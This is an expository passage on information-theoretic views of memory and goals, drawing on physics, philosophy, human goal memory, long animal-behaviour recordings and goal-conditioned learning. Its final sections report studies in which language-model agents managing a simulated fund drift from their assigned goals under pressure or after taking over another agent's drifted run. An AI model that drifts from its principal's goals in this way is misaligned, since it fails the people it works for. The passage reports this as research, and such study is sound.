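Tₑ and Tₘ are the temperatures of the environment and the memory, C is the memory's heat capacity, and k is Boltzmann's constant, which links temperature to energy. τₘ is the time the memory takes to settle by itself, and τₑₘ is the time it takes to reach the temperature of its environment. The result is in nats, each equal to about 1.44 bits.

This limit is very high for everyday objects. A gram of water at 300 kelvin in an environment at 330 kelvin could hold up to about 4 × 10¹⁹ bits, even if τₘ were only a hundredth of τₑₘ. The formula is more useful for showing when memory is impossible. The limit is zero when the two temperatures are equal, and it shrinks with τₘ if traces fade too quickly.

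### Action as a trace on the world

*Agency in Physics* (Rovelli, 2020) describes a memory as a trace that the world leaves on an agent, and an action as a trace that an agent leaves on the world. Both require a past imbalance and a system that settles slowly enough to hold the trace.

In his model of action, a warm agent occasionally touches one of N parts of a cooler world and heats it. This selects one of N alternatives, or log₂ N bits of information, and the increase in entropy again limits that information. Even to choose between two alternatives, the agent needs excess thermal energy well above the average energy of one degree of freedom in the world.

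This supports the idea that memories and goals point in opposite directions in time, but the model agent doesn't have a goal. Nothing in its state beforehand indicates which part of the world it will heat, so the information appears only when it acts. Rovelli also discusses agents whose values, rules or programs fully determine what they choose, and says that the choice itself then produces no entropy. An agent with a lasting goal is closer to these agents. When the guard with standing instructions turns north at the second junction, the turn reveals a bit that was already in the guard's memory.

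Ebtekar and Hutter also doubt that decisions need to be random. They regard a decision as the output of an algorithm that estimates the results of several possible actions and picks the best.

### Records and the arrow of time

Long before Rovelli's model, philosophers were trying to explain why records concern only the past. Mason writes in *A Non-Idealised Account of Records* that Hans Reichenbach defined records as subsystems with lower entropy than their surroundings. A line of footprints on a smooth beach fits this definition.

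David Albert's more detailed account compares records to measurements. A measuring device starts in a known "ready state", interacts with something and ends in a different state, and the difference gives information about the interaction. For example, if a billiard ball was rolling ten seconds ago and is now at rest, it probably hit another ball in between. But to know that the ball was rolling, we seem to need another record with its own ready state, and so on. Albert ends this regress with the Past Hypothesis, the assumption that the universe began in a state of very low entropy. This makes it likely that recording devices were in their ready states, even if their users have never heard of the hypothesis.

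Wolpert and Kipper (2024), in *Memory Systems, the Epistemic Arrow of Time, and the Second Law*, find a gap in this account. Albert and fellow philosopher Barry Loewer rely on examples such as a half-melted block of ice, whose entropy is increasing. But we also know more about the weather five weeks ago than five weeks from now, although a weather system's entropy typically stays about the same. Wolpert and Kipper therefore look at how the memory got into its ready state.

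A memory can carry information about other times in two ways. Someone can use part of a computer's memory to work out what another part contained earlier or will contain later, but only if they know which program is running. Someone can read a photograph or a footprint without being able to calculate how the rest of the world has changed. This second kind of memory depends on a process that first put it into a known state, such as a tide that smoothed the beach. In practice such a process increases total entropy, so it has to lie in the past, and the memory can only be about events after it.

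The ready state itself can have high or low entropy. If stones on the floor of a cave spell out "Help!", we infer that a person arranged them, because we assume that they were earlier scattered at random, a high-entropy state. Wiping a flash drive, by contrast, sets every bit to zero, the lowest entropy possible, but the equipment that wipes it produces more than enough entropy to compensate.

Ebtekar and Hutter agree that records concern only the past, but they don't think the second law of thermodynamics is the fundamental reason. They define a record as a system that encodes the state of another system at some other time, whatever rules the other system follows. In their example, one system takes a random step, a second system copies its position, and the first then takes another random step. The copy is correct whatever rule governed the first step. But no copy made at that moment could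 also match the final position under every possible rule for the second step.

Ebtekar and Hutter point out that memory can, in principle, be reset without producing entropy. The second law also allows two separate systems to become correlated by chance, as long as the entropy of each rises enough. Ebtekar and Hutter rule out such correlations with assumptions about causes, and derive the arrow of records from those assumptions. They prove their results only for a simplified model, and leave open how far the results apply to the real universe.

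The time-direction test works on either view, since both sides accept that records concern the past and that interventions affect the future. But the debate shows that, for the backward half of the test, an investigator who wants to read a state as a memory needs some idea of what the state would have been like if the event had not happened. For example, the investigator can learn what the shopper bought from the detective's note only if the page was blank when the detective entered the shop.

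Mason argues that a known ready state is often neither necessary nor sufficient. A tracker who sees a broken branch can tell that an animal has passed without knowing the branch's exact state at any earlier time, because branches don't normally break on their own. Even with a known ready state, later disturbances can make a trace unreadable. Mason therefore defines a record as a correlation with a past event that survives noise, often through redundancy. A single blue pixel might be an error, but it is credible when the pixels around it show a blue sky.

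### States that are hard to classify

Remembered instructions are both memories and goals. The shopper's list carries 0.53 bits about the breakfast request and 0.53 bits about the purchase, so it passes both halves of the test, as does the guard's memory of the owner's instructions. "Memory" and "goal" are therefore better understood as roles a state can have than as separate classes of state.

Even an inborn goal may also be a stored memory. Ebtekar and Hutter note that genes encode traits that suited an organism's ancestors, which makes genes a record of past generations. A bird's inborn drive to build a nest could then be both a trace of the conditions its ancestors faced and a goal for the coming spring.

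A forecast describes a future event but doesn't cause it. Astronomers can use photographs of the planets to work out where the planets will be later. Wolpert and Kipper call this apparent information about the future a "red herring", since the photographs record only past positions and the astronomers calculate the rest. *Quantum Pasts and the Utility of History* similarly describes predictions as approximate "records of the future" that a system computes mainly from its records of the past. Changing a weather forecast from sun to rain doesn't make it rain, so the forecast fails the forward half of the test with respect to the weather. It might still make people carry umbrellas, so an investigator has to specify which later event they are testing.

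Some forecasts cause what they predict. If a newspaper predicts a sugar shortage, worried shoppers may buy up all the sugar. An experimenter could prevent the shortage by changing the prediction, so the prediction passes the forward half of the test even if the journalist only meant to describe the future. Anscombe's comparison helps distinguish such a prediction from a goal. If an unexpected delivery keeps the shelves full, the journalist corrects the prediction, while someone who wanted a shortage would try to stop the next delivery.

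Memories that guide action are harder to separate from goals. The shopper remembers which aisle the tea is in, and anyone who could alter that memory would send the shopper to the wrong aisle. This memory therefore passes the forward half too, but two further comparisons set it apart from the list:

- Altering the memory changes the shopper's route, but a shopper who keeps looking still comes home with tea. Rewriting the list changes what the shopper brings home.
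- If there is no tea in the aisle, the shopper corrects the memory and doesn't carry tea to that aisle to make the memory true. If there is coffee in the basket by mistake, the shopper puts it back and gets tea.

The second comparison can fail, because people also change their goals to fit the world. If the shop has run out of tea, the shopper might cross it off the list and write "coffee". An investigator would need to see how the agent responds to many different obstacles, including ones it can overcome.

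The forward half of the test also can't identify agents by itself, because things that aren't agents can pass it. For example, changing a crater's shape changes where rainwater later collects. The test can help sort the states inside something already known to be an agent, but accounts that define agency through interventions need further conditions.

### Human goals as memory items

Many psychological theories once gave goals a special kind of memory. A common choice was a stack, which returns the most recently added goal first and never loses any of them. Altmann and Trafton (2002), in *Memory for goals*, propose that people store goals in the same way as other facts and events, and forget them in the same way too. In their model, each item in memory has a level of activation, and the most active goal directs behaviour. The activation is

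m = ln(n/√T)

where n is the number of times the person has retrieved the goal and T is the time since they formed it. Each retrieval strengthens the goal, and it fades as time passes. Random noise also makes the activation fluctuate, so a person sometimes retrieves the wrong goal.

The model allows one retrieval every 100 milliseconds. If T is counted in steps of that length, someone who spends two seconds strengthening a new goal retrieves it 20 times and raises its activation to about 1.5. If they never retrieve it again, its activation falls to zero, the retrieval threshold, 40 seconds after they formed the goal. If they strengthen it for only half a second, its activation falls to the threshold 2.5 seconds after they formed it.

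Too much strengthening can be a problem, because old goals compete with new ones. Suppose a person forms a new goal every seven seconds and strengthens each for the same length of time. If we ignore noise and later retrievals, one second of strengthening puts the newest goal 1.04 units of activation ahead of the previous one, but four seconds puts it only 0.51 ahead, because the previous goal is stronger too. A goal that is too strong can also keep influencing behaviour after the person has achieved it.

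When a person sets a goal aside for a newer one, the older goal usually becomes less active. According to the model, they can return to it only through a cue that they linked to the goal before setting it aside. The cue may be an object in front of them or a thought.

Altmann and Trafton tested the model on data from an earlier experiment with the Tower of Hanoi. In this puzzle, people move a pile of disks of different sizes between three pegs, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. To move the largest disk, they first have to clear the others out of the way, so they form a subgoal for each and have to remember some subgoals while working on others. In the model, the disks serve as cues.

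With four disks, participants who solved the puzzle in the minimum 15 moves took an average of 9.7 seconds over the first move, 6.6 over the ninth and 5.4 over the thirteenth. Even-numbered moves took only about two seconds. In the model, the long pauses are spent forming and strengthening a series of goals, and they shorten because fewer disks remain to be placed. The model accounted for 99% of the variance in the times for four disks and 95% for five. When Altmann and Trafton disabled the model's ability to retrieve old goals, it had to plan again from the beginning much more often, and it accounted for 52% of the variance for five disks.

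This good fit doesn't rule out a special store for goals, because a model with a stack fitted the times equally well. The errors give better evidence. The stack model always solves the puzzle in the fewest possible moves, while people don't. Altmann and Trafton fixed their model's settings after fitting the times, then used it to predict how many moves people would need on average:

| Puzzle | Fewest possible moves | Model's prediction | Participants' average |
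|---|---|---|---|
| Four disks | 15 | 17.7 | 19.2 |
| Five disks | 31 | 50.6 | 53.5 |

Both predictions are within 10% of the observed averages, but there are only two of them. The experiment didn't test the model's claim about how people recover old goals, which would have required varying the cues. People also had to remember subgoals only for seconds, so the experiment provides little evidence about goals that last for years.

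The model also fits everyday mistakes, such as taking cash from a machine and leaving the bank card behind. Wanting the cash cues the whole procedure, and that cue is gone once people have the money. Altmann and Trafton suggest that people usually remember the card because they have learned to link it to an earlier step.

An experiment by Goschke and Kuhl, which Altmann and Trafton discuss, comes close to a laboratory version of Anscombe's example of the shopper and the detective. Participants learned two short scripts, such as one for setting a table. They then found out which script they would perform and which they would watch someone else perform. When tested on words from the scripts, they better remembered the one they were going to perform. Some psychologists concluded that the mind stores intentions in a special way. Altmann and Trafton point out that participants had two seconds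 between the instruction and the test, long enough to rehearse the script they would soon have to recall. They predict that the advantage would shrink if participants had less opportunity to rehearse.

Goals may have no special power to persist. A shopping list and a telephone number may both last in human memory because people retrieve them and come across reminders. If so, how long a state lasts can't show whether it is a goal, and the evidence has to come from the state's effects.

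Some patients with frontal lobe damage understand a task and can describe it, but don't carry it out. An investigator could learn the instructions in full from the patients' answers to questions, but would learn little or nothing about them from the patients' actions.

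## What do long recordings of animals show?

Researchers have to infer an animal's goals from its behaviour. Cameras and tracking software can now follow every movement of a fly, worm, fish or mouse for an hour or more. In some of these recordings, an animal's behaviour carries information about what it will do hundreds of movements later. This might reflect a goal, some other internal state, or a flaw in the measurement.

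### Why slow decay is hard to measure

Unrelated things can look related when there is too little data. Suppose someone tosses two fair coins together twice. A quarter of the time, each coin lands once on each side, so one coin seems to predict the other perfectly and the estimated mutual information is 1 bit. Otherwise the estimate is zero. The average estimate is therefore 0.25 bits, although the true value is zero.

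Treves and Panzeri, in *The Upward Bias in Measures of Information Derived from Limited Data Samples*, calculate this bias so that researchers can subtract it. For two unrelated variables with K possible values each and N independent observations, the largest term is

(K − 1)² / (2N ln 2) bits

One fly might make 10,000 movements of 117 kinds in an hour, for which the formula gives a bias of about 0.97 bits. The formula is only a rough guide when data are this scarce, but a bias of that size would hide the weak correlations that remain at long lags. *Limitations to estimating mutual information in large neural populations* analyses the extreme case, in which every recorded pattern of brain activity is different. The simplest estimate then equals the entropy of the stimulus, however weakly the brain responds to it.

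The observations are also far from independent. A fly that stands still for ten seconds fills 1,000 video frames, but those frames contain little more information than one. Bialek and Shaevitz (2023), in *Long time scales, individual differences, and scale invariance in animal behavior*, point out that if correlations last long enough, a single recording never contains truly independent samples. Subtracting a fly's average behaviour also distorts the measured correlations, because it forces them to add up to zero over the recording. Positive correlations at short lags then produce spurious negative ones at longer lags.

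Longer recordings provide more data, but they also give the animal and its surroundings time to change. For *Capturing continuous, long timescale behavioral changes in Drosophila melanogaster postural data*, McKenzie-Smith, Wolf and colleagues (2023) filmed 47 fruit flies continuously for several days, until they died. The flies moved more by day than by night, and became more active shortly before the lights came on. Flies in the warmer experiments behaved differently from the others, and the difference grew each day. From the fourth day, the flies spent more time idle as they weakened on a diet that lacked nutrients. Because of changes like these, a fly's behaviour at one time predicts its behaviour hours later, even if the fly remembers nothing.

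Pooling recordings from many animals also provides more data, but lasting differences between the animals can then look like memory. *Neuronal control of locomotor handedness in Drosophila* (Buchanan, Kain and de Bivort, 2014) found that individual flies differ strikingly in how they choose between left and right as they walk. Bialek and Shaevitz write that each individual has "an infinite memory of its own identity", which produces the same kind of plateau as the guards with permanent instructions. Testing the same flies in a new setting doesn't cleanly remove the problem. According to *Individuality across environmental context in Drosophila melanogaster*, a fly's individual behaviour changes little over days but can depend heavily on the situation.

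### Separating memory from individuality

Bialek and Shaevitz found a way to measure long memory and individual differences together. They used recordings of 59 flies from an inbred laboratory stock, each of which walked around a featureless arena for an hour. An automated analysis had sorted the flies' movements into 122 behavioural states, including several forms of grooming. Their method has three steps:

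1. Pick a random window of length T from each fly's recording, and calculate the fraction of the window that the fly spent in each state.
2. Measure how much these fractions vary from fly to fly, and add up the variances for all the states.
3. Repeat with longer and longer windows.

If all the flies had the same habits and quickly forgot what they had been doing, the variance would fall in proportion to 1/T, as it does for averages of independent coin tosses. Long memory makes it fall more slowly, because a longer window adds fewer independent samples. Permanent differences between flies make it level off above zero. Bialek and Shaevitz therefore fitted the curve

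variance = A(t₀/T)^(2Δ) + B

where t₀ is the length of one video frame, A sets the size of the part due to memory, and B is the variance due to individual differences. The scaling dimension Δ determines how slowly the memory part falls.

The curve with Δ = 0.180 fitted the data closely for windows from 7 seconds to an hour, a roughly 500-fold range. With this Δ, doubling the window reduces the memory part by only 22%, compared with 50% for independent samples. The window must be almost seven times as long to halve the memory part.

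Two further measurements gave almost the same value. Using the cube of the differences between flies instead of the square gave 0.181, and treating each pair of successive frames as a single state gave 0.179. A mixture of unrelated processes with different speeds can look like a single power law, but Bialek and Shaevitz argue that a simple mixture would not easily reproduce all three results.

They estimate that individual differences account for less than 1% of the total frame-to-frame variance. This figure understates how much individuality matters over longer periods, because averaging shrinks the memory part but leaves B unchanged. With their fitted values, the memory part is 0.0094 for a one-hour window and B is 0.0060. If the power law continued, the two would be equal at about three and a half hours. Flies from a less inbred stock might also differ more from one another.

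Long memory can also be mistaken for individuality. A researcher who compared the flies' average behaviour over the hour might attribute all the variance between them to lasting differences. Bialek and Shaevitz put that variance at about five times what lasting differences actually cause, although their fitted values imply a factor nearer 2.6. By either estimate, most of the apparent individuality would disappear in a long enough recording.

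### A thousand transitions

*Predictability and hierarchy in Drosophila behavior* (Berman, Bialek and Shaevitz, 2016), an earlier study of the same recordings, measured time in transitions from one movement to the next. It distinguished 117 movements and measured how often each one followed each of the others. In a Markov chain with these transition probabilities, the fly's past would stop mattering after about 30 transitions.

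The real flies' behaviour was still far from random after 100 transitions, and even after 1,000. To estimate how much of this was noise, Berman and colleagues shuffled the order of the movements and measured the structure that remained. The slowest mode stayed above this noise floor until its apparent decay rate had fallen to about one in a thousand per transition. The team analysed each fly separately before averaging, so permanent differences between flies can't explain the result. They equate 1,000 transitions with roughly 20 minutes, but their flies made about 10,000 transitions an hour, which would make it closer to six minutes.

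The visible movements can't carry this information by themselves, so Berman and colleagues infer that the fly has internal states that the camera can't record. These states correspond to the address in the walker's pocket.

They also tested whether the behaviour is hierarchical. For each lag and each number of groups from 2 to 25, they sorted the 117 movements so that the present group would predict the later movement as well as possible. The finer groups turned out to be mostly subdivisions of the coarser ones, although the method did not require this. Fine groups helped to predict the near future, while broad ones, such as locomotion or movements of the front of the body, were enough to predict the distant future.

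This is good evidence for a hierarchy of movements, but not enough to establish a hierarchy of goals. A fly that is cleaning any one of its legs may well still be grooming 50 transitions later. That could be because the fly is trying to get clean, or because each kind of movement tends to lead to similar ones.

Alba, Berman and colleagues (2020), in *Exploring a strongly non-Markovian animal behavior*, sorted the movements into just two groups, chosen to preserve as much information as possible from one transition to the next. One group contained relatively rapid movements, and the other contained walking and idling. Memory was still detectable out to about 1,000 transitions, even though the groups were chosen to preserve information across only one. With two states instead of 117, the bias formula gives less than 0.0001 bits for one fly, so scarce data are a much less likely explanation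 for this memory.

Alba and colleagues described these sequences with a simple model in which the fly's state at each moment depends on its states at all other moments, with a strength that falls as the inverse square of the time between them. Together, these influences usually strongly favoured one group or the other, as if the fly were switching between two internal biases. A hidden Markov model would need infinitely many hidden states to reproduce this pattern exactly, but a finite number could approximate it for an hour.

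The slow variable could be arousal, meaning how active or alert the fly is. Alba and colleagues note that when the 2016 method used only two groups, the division that best predicted future movements was almost exactly moving versus idle. A fly can switch between activity and rest without aiming at anything. The finding also extends to flight. Maye, Hsieh and colleagues (2007), in *Order in Spontaneous Behavior*, report a fractal pattern, one that looks similar on different timescales, in the turns of tethered flies.

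### When slow adaptation looks like memory

Heavy tails are another sign of long timescales. A distribution has a heavy tail if very long episodes are much more common than in an exponential distribution. Costa, Sridhar and colleagues (2024), in *Fluctuating landscapes and heavy tails in animal behavior*, found heavy tails in *C. elegans*, a tiny worm that alternates between fairly straight runs and bouts of turning called pirouettes. They analysed 12 worms that explored a plate for 35 minutes after leaving their food.

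A model with constant switching rates couldn't reproduce the longest runs and pirouettes, but a model whose rates changed during the recording could. The longer the worms go without food, the fewer pirouettes they make, so they search farther away.

Changing rates produce heavy tails. Suppose a worm's runs last 10 seconds on average in the first half of a recording and 100 seconds in the second. It makes about ten times as many runs in the first half, so the overall average is 18 seconds. About 3.3% of all its runs last longer than 100 seconds, compared with 0.4% for an exponential distribution with the same average. If the rate drifts over a wide enough range, the tail can become a power law. Costa and colleagues show that their model can produce the same power law reported in organisms from bacteria to sharks. This law might be a by-product of adaptation, although some researchers had explained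 it as an efficient search strategy favoured by evolution.

Costa and colleagues also studied seven worms with a mutation in the gene *npr-1*. These worms' pirouette rate didn't change over time, their heavy tails were gone, and correlations in their behaviour vanished within a minute. The theory predicts this, but the mutants were on food and the normal worms were not, so the food might explain the difference. Recording normal worms on food and mutants off it would separate the two explanations. Data from 11 young zebrafish also support the theory. A moving dot chased them every two minutes for at least an hour, and their behaviour changed as they got used to it. Again, only a model with changing rates reproduced the heavy tails.

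The worms may well have had the goal of finding food. But if all 12 sought food for the whole recording, that goal never varied and so contributed nothing to the correlations. The way they searched did vary. To test whether this change was adaptation to the loss of food, an experimenter could put the worms back on food and remove it again. If it was, their pirouette rate should jump back up and then start to fall as before.

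Costa and colleagues suggest that the flies' power law could also come from internal states that drift over about an hour. Bialek and Shaevitz's three measurements agree with each other, which counts against a simple mixture of speeds but perhaps not against every kind of drift. The flies had only five minutes to get used to the arena, so they may still have been adapting during filming. If so, flies that had spent a day in the arena before filming should show weaker long memory.

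### Motivation in fish and mice

*Uncovering multiscale structure in the variability of larval zebrafish navigation* (Sridhar, Vergassola and colleagues, 2024) analysed recordings of 463 young zebrafish in 14 situations, including light, darkness and the presence of prey. The recordings lasted from 30 minutes to three hours. These fish swim in short bursts, and a single burst didn't predict the next ones well, so the researchers built a Markov model from sequences of five bursts.

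The model had three long-lived modes. The slowest tracked how much the fish changed direction, which separated "cruising" from "wandering". The second combined turning with speed. The third was a preference for left or right, which looks more like the flies' handedness than a goal. The first two could serve a goal, because in simulations wandering was better for searching nearby and fast cruising was better for reaching distant areas.

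Fish that had grown up with live prey tended to search locally even in an arena without any, while fish that had never encountered prey mostly cruised. The slow state therefore seems to be a trace of past feeding, which satisfies the backward half of the time-direction test. However, the experienced fish swam in a smaller arena, which may have caused part of the difference.

Fish in the same situation also behaved differently. Some fish with prey in front of them swam as if they were exploring and rarely turned their eyes inward, which young zebrafish do when they hunt. Sridhar and colleagues suggest that hidden motivational states explain this difference. Hunger could be one such state. Feeding some of the fish just before the recording would test this. If hunger is a cause, the fed fish should explore more, even if they grew up with prey.

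The best evidence for persistent goals comes from mice. In *Spontaneous behavior is a succession of self-directed tasks*, Weinreb, Kannan and colleagues (2026) divided mouse behaviour into syllables, movements such as turning or rearing that last less than a second. They then looked for longer-lasting states that differ in the order of the syllables. A mouse can use every syllable in every state, much as a person can use the same steps to walk to different places (Datta Lab, *Why is my mouse doing that?*, 2026).

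The states lasted from seconds to minutes, and each matched something the mouse could do in its surroundings, such as follow a wall, investigate an object or groom itself. New objects in the arena brought new states. Activity in the prefrontal cortex, a brain region involved in pursuing goals, also changed with the state. For example, while a mouse ran along a wall, this activity more strongly reflected the mouse's position and movement relative to the wall. That signal faded when the mouse turned to something else.

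These states have more specific content than arousal, so it is reasonable to interpret them as short-lived goals, though Datta Lab accepts that this can't be proved directly. A useful test would be to move an object while a mouse approaches it. As with the jammed lock, a mouse that is only running through a fixed sequence might keep going to where the object had been.

### What hierarchical Markov models imply

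Models like the one for mice have two layers, with hidden states that change slowly and visible behaviours that change quickly. Vastola and Rajan (2026), in *Implications of hierarchical Markov models of behavior*, work out what follows if such a model is correct. They treat each combination of a hidden state and a behaviour as one state of a larger Markov chain, and apply their results to a model of mouse behaviour that has five hidden states.

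When the hidden states change much more slowly than the behaviours, the larger chain has two sets of timescales. The fast ones are close to those of the behaviours within each hidden state, and the slow ones come from switches between hidden states. The mouse model follows this pattern, and its longest timescales don't appear in any of the five behaviour-only chains. A slow hidden state would therefore produce long memory in behaviour, whatever that state represents.

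Vastola and Rajan also derive an approximation for how much the present state reveals about the state a time τ later. For a chain that looks the same forwards and backwards, it reduces to

I(τ) ≈ ½ Σ e^(−2τ/τₖ)

where τₖ is the timescale of mode k and the result is in nats. Each mode's contribution fades twice as fast as the mode itself, in agreement with the squared factor in Lin and Tegmark's result.

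Real behaviour often looks different when played in reverse. Vastola and Rajan measure this irreversibility by the entropy production rate, which compares how often each transition occurs with how often its reverse does. Suppose an animal moves around a ring of behaviours, forwards at rate a and backwards at rate b. The entropy production rate is then (a − b) log₂(a/b), which is zero when the rates are equal and 6 bits per second when a is 4 per second and b is 1 per second. All five hidden states in the mouse model were irreversible, and social engagement had about twice the entropy production rate of the others.

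An animal that pursues goals will often do things in a fixed order, but a grooming routine can have a fixed order too, so irreversibility doesn't prove that an animal has goals. A record of behaviour alone can also hide irreversibility. Suppose a mouse gets hungry while resting, starts to eat, becomes full while eating, and then rests again. The full cycle runs in only one direction, but a record of just "eating" and "resting" looks the same forwards and backwards.

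Vastola and Rajan acknowledge that the results depend on how finely a researcher divides behaviour. For example, a model with only two states, "active" and "inactive", is always reversible. Vastola and Rajan also assume that every state can be reached from every other, which rules out both permanent differences between animals and any goal that an animal keeps for life.

### Finding out what the slow variable is

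Mazzucato (2022), in *Neural mechanisms underlying the temporal organization of naturalistic animal behavior*, describes three levels of behaviour: actions, which usually last less than a second; sequences of actions, which last up to a few seconds; and activities such as foraging, which are typically aimed at a goal and can last minutes or hours. A goal is therefore a plausible explanation for any slow variable, but arousal and expectation may also explain it, since Mazzucato notes that they can affect behaviour at every level.

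The flies in the empty arena show long memory with no evident goal. They might have wanted to escape for the entire hour, but something must have varied during the recording to produce the correlations. Different experiments could help to identify it:

| Possible slow variable | Experiment | What would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptation to the arena | Let some flies live in the arena for a day before filming | These flies show much less long memory |
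| Hunger | Feed half the flies just before filming | Fed and unfed flies behave differently at first, then become more alike |
| Arousal | Startle the flies with a puff of air | Many activities change together, and the effect fades over minutes |
| A changing goal | Give the flies several things to approach, and move or block the one a fly is heading for | The fly changes its route but keeps heading for the same thing |

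Researchers have already used mice in an experiment like the second one. *Hunger modulates exploration through suppression of dopamine signaling* compares hungry and well-fed mice in the same arena. Even when the arena was empty, the hungry mice used different syllables and put them together in more predictable sequences, so hunger can change the structure of behaviour when there is no food to find.

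A persistent variable may also be just a style of movement. *Intrinsic Goals for Autonomous Agents* (Kutscher, Keller et al., 2026) draws on recordings of flies that walked on a ball in darkness with their heads fixed. Activity in one brain region weakly predicted whether a fly would turn left or right 8 to 15 seconds later. Kutscher and colleagues trained simulated flies with 20 methods, none of which rewarded them for reaching anything in particular. The method that best matched the real flies gives the agent an extra input, called a skill, and rewards it for behaving in recognisably different ways under different skills. The simulated flies' internal activity also predicted their turns seconds ahead, and different skills reproduced much of the variation in turning bias between real flies.

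More than one explanation in the table can also be true at once. A hungry fly may be more active and looking for food, and feeding it could end both the extra activity and the search. Only the last experiment could show that the fly had been looking for something.

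## How long do goals last in artificial agents?

Researchers can set an artificial agent's goal, change it and rerun the same situation, which is hard to do with a fly. Some train simulated robots on recordings of earlier behaviour and study how much an action reveals about where the path later led. Others give a language-model agent a goal and check whether it still acts on that goal many steps later.

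### Later states as goals

*An Informational Curse of Horizon in Goal-Conditioned Policy Learning* is about agents that learn from recordings how to reach goals. Each training example consists of a state, the action that followed it, and a later state from the same recording, which is labeled as the goal. From these examples, the agent learns which action suits a given state and goal.

Let A be the action at time t, and compare the state k steps later with the state m steps later, where m is larger. Zhou, Dong and Kao prove that the more distant state never carries more information about the action:

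I(A;Sₜ₊ₘ|Sₜ) ≤ I(A;Sₜ₊ₖ|Sₜ)

This is the data-processing inequality with the present state given, and the proof uses the same identity as Lang's lemma about lossless steps:

I(A;Sₜ₊ₖ|Sₜ) = I(A;Sₜ₊ₘ|Sₜ) + I(A;Sₜ₊ₖ|Sₜ,Sₜ₊ₘ)

It holds because the distant state adds no information about the action once we know the nearer one. The last term is how much more information the nearer state gives about the action than the distant one does, which cannot be negative.

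The information strictly falls when two states that support different beliefs about the action can lead to the same later state. Suppose a robot puts three cubes in their places, and all six possible orders are equally likely. After one cube, the state shows which cube the robot picked up first, which is 1.58 bits of information. After two cubes, 0.58 bits remain, and after three there are none, because every order ends in the same arrangement. Paths also merge when an agent makes a mistake and later corrects it.

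The proof assumes that the recorded agent chose each action from the current state alone. An agent that remembers a goal can violate this assumption, as the guard in the building with two courtyards does. The guard's position in the middle corridor gives no information about which way it first turned, but its position in the second arm gives that information again.

### Training on distant goals

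Distant goals are harder to reach anyway, so a low success rate doesn't show that training on them did harm. Zhou and colleagues separated the two effects with an oracle planner, a program with access to the best route. During testing, it gave each agent a series of subgoals a fixed number of steps ahead. The agents faced the same tasks and the same distance to the next subgoal, and differed only in the goals they had been trained on.

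Agents that learned purely by imitating recorded actions did much worse after training on distant goals, even though the test subgoals were close. Performance fell less for agents trained by reinforcement learning, which also estimate how valuable each action is. Zhou and colleagues explain the difference with a limit on how far a trained policy can depart from one that ignores the goal. The limit is the sum of two terms. The first grows with the differences in estimated value between actions, and the second is I(A;G|S), the quantity that van Dijk's agents minimise. Only the second term applies to agents that learn purely by imitation.

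The distance of the goals alone doesn't explain the damage, because agents could still do well after training on some distant goals if nearer ones were more common. Labelling unrelated states as goals, however, hurt every method.

The researchers also measured how much an agent's action changed when they slightly altered its inputs. After training on distant goals, the agents responded relatively less to the goal and more to the current state, whether the goal was near or far. This sensitivity measures dependence only locally and doesn't estimate mutual information.

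Their remedy, Sobolev bootstrapping, first trains a teacher only on nearby goals. A second agent then trains on goals at all distances while imitating the teacher's actions and how those actions respond to small changes in the state. Compared with copying the actions alone, this raised the success rate in 13 of 16 simulated environments and changed it by at most two percentage points in the other three. With three cubes, success rose from 4% to 30%, and in the largest maze for a four-legged robot it rose from 73% to 87%. Some of the improvement in the mazes may have come from the teacher's smaller network. The second agent also became more sensitive to the goal, although it had copied only the teacher's sensitivity to the state.

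These results do not show that an agent's own goal fades. The "goal" in each example is a state the agent reached later in the recording, which it may not have wanted to reach. If a walker bound for a village falls into a ditch, the program may label the ditch as the goal. A walker with no destination would also produce some of this information, because a step to the left makes later positions on the left more likely. The proposition describes how long the consequences of one action remain distinguishable, which is different from the persistence claim that a goal keeps affecting new actions over time.

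### Goal drift in language-model agents

A language-model agent repeatedly reads a text called its context and writes a response. It often uses a software tool too, and the tool's output is added to the context. The context contains the agent's instructions and a record of its run so far, and its length is limited to a certain number of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model itself usually doesn't change during a run, so an assigned goal normally lasts as text that the agent rereads at every step. Unlike human goals, which weaken unless people retrieve them, text in the context doesn't weaken.

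Agents can still depart from an assigned goal over a long run, which researchers call goal drift. There are three possible explanations:

- The goal was lost, because the instruction is no longer in the context.
- The goal was outweighed. The instruction is still there, but newer input has more influence on the agent's actions.
- The goal was replaced, and the agent now pursues a different one.

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, tested four models as managers of a simulated investment fund. They instructed each agent either to maximise profits or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. They then gave it news articles and emails with arguments for the other goal, but no direct order to change. The drift score was the fall in the share of the budget spent on suitable stocks, compared with a run without this pressure.

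After 30 steps, agents with the profit goal scored from 0.51 to 0.93, and those with the emissions goal scored from 0.25 to 0.37. Agents drifted much less when they were also instructed to treat their goal as the only one and ignore the other.

In a harder test, agents were told to pursue profit temporarily, then return to cutting emissions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed no drift in its purchases in any of 240 runs, some of which included 64 steps of seeking profit and over 90,000 tokens. However, it sometimes failed to sell a few of its old stocks. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 steps of seeking profit.

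The instructions stayed in the context, but they might have lost influence as they became more distant. To test this, Arike and colleagues replaced the profit-seeking phase with a single token repeated to the same length. Drift was much lower on nearly every measure, so distance explains little of the drift. They then restored the incoming messages but replaced the agents' replies with random strings. The more of these replies there were, the more the agents drifted, which suggests that the agents were copying the pattern of their earlier behaviour. This evidence is weaker, because an agent that writes random strings can't buy any stocks and so gets the maximum drift score without pursuing another goal.

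### Drift that passes from one agent to another

Newer models resisted the same pressures much better. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) ran the investment task with GPT-5.1, GPT-5-mini, Qwen3-235B, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5. With the profit goal and a strongly worded prompt, all five barely drifted over 30 steps.

But when these models took over a run in which GPT-4o mini had already drifted from its goal, Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash drifted further over the next ten steps. The versions of Gemini and Claude that reason before answering usually identified the right goal but struggled to pursue it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini recovered consistently. In a second simulation, where agents set the order of patients in an emergency room, every model except Qwen3-235B recovered after a similar takeover.

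Some of this drift may not involve a change of goal. In some investment runs, agents put new money into the right stocks but kept the wrong ones they already held. GPT-5-mini's drift disappeared when the instructions stated that the whole budget included existing stocks, so the model may have misunderstood the task.

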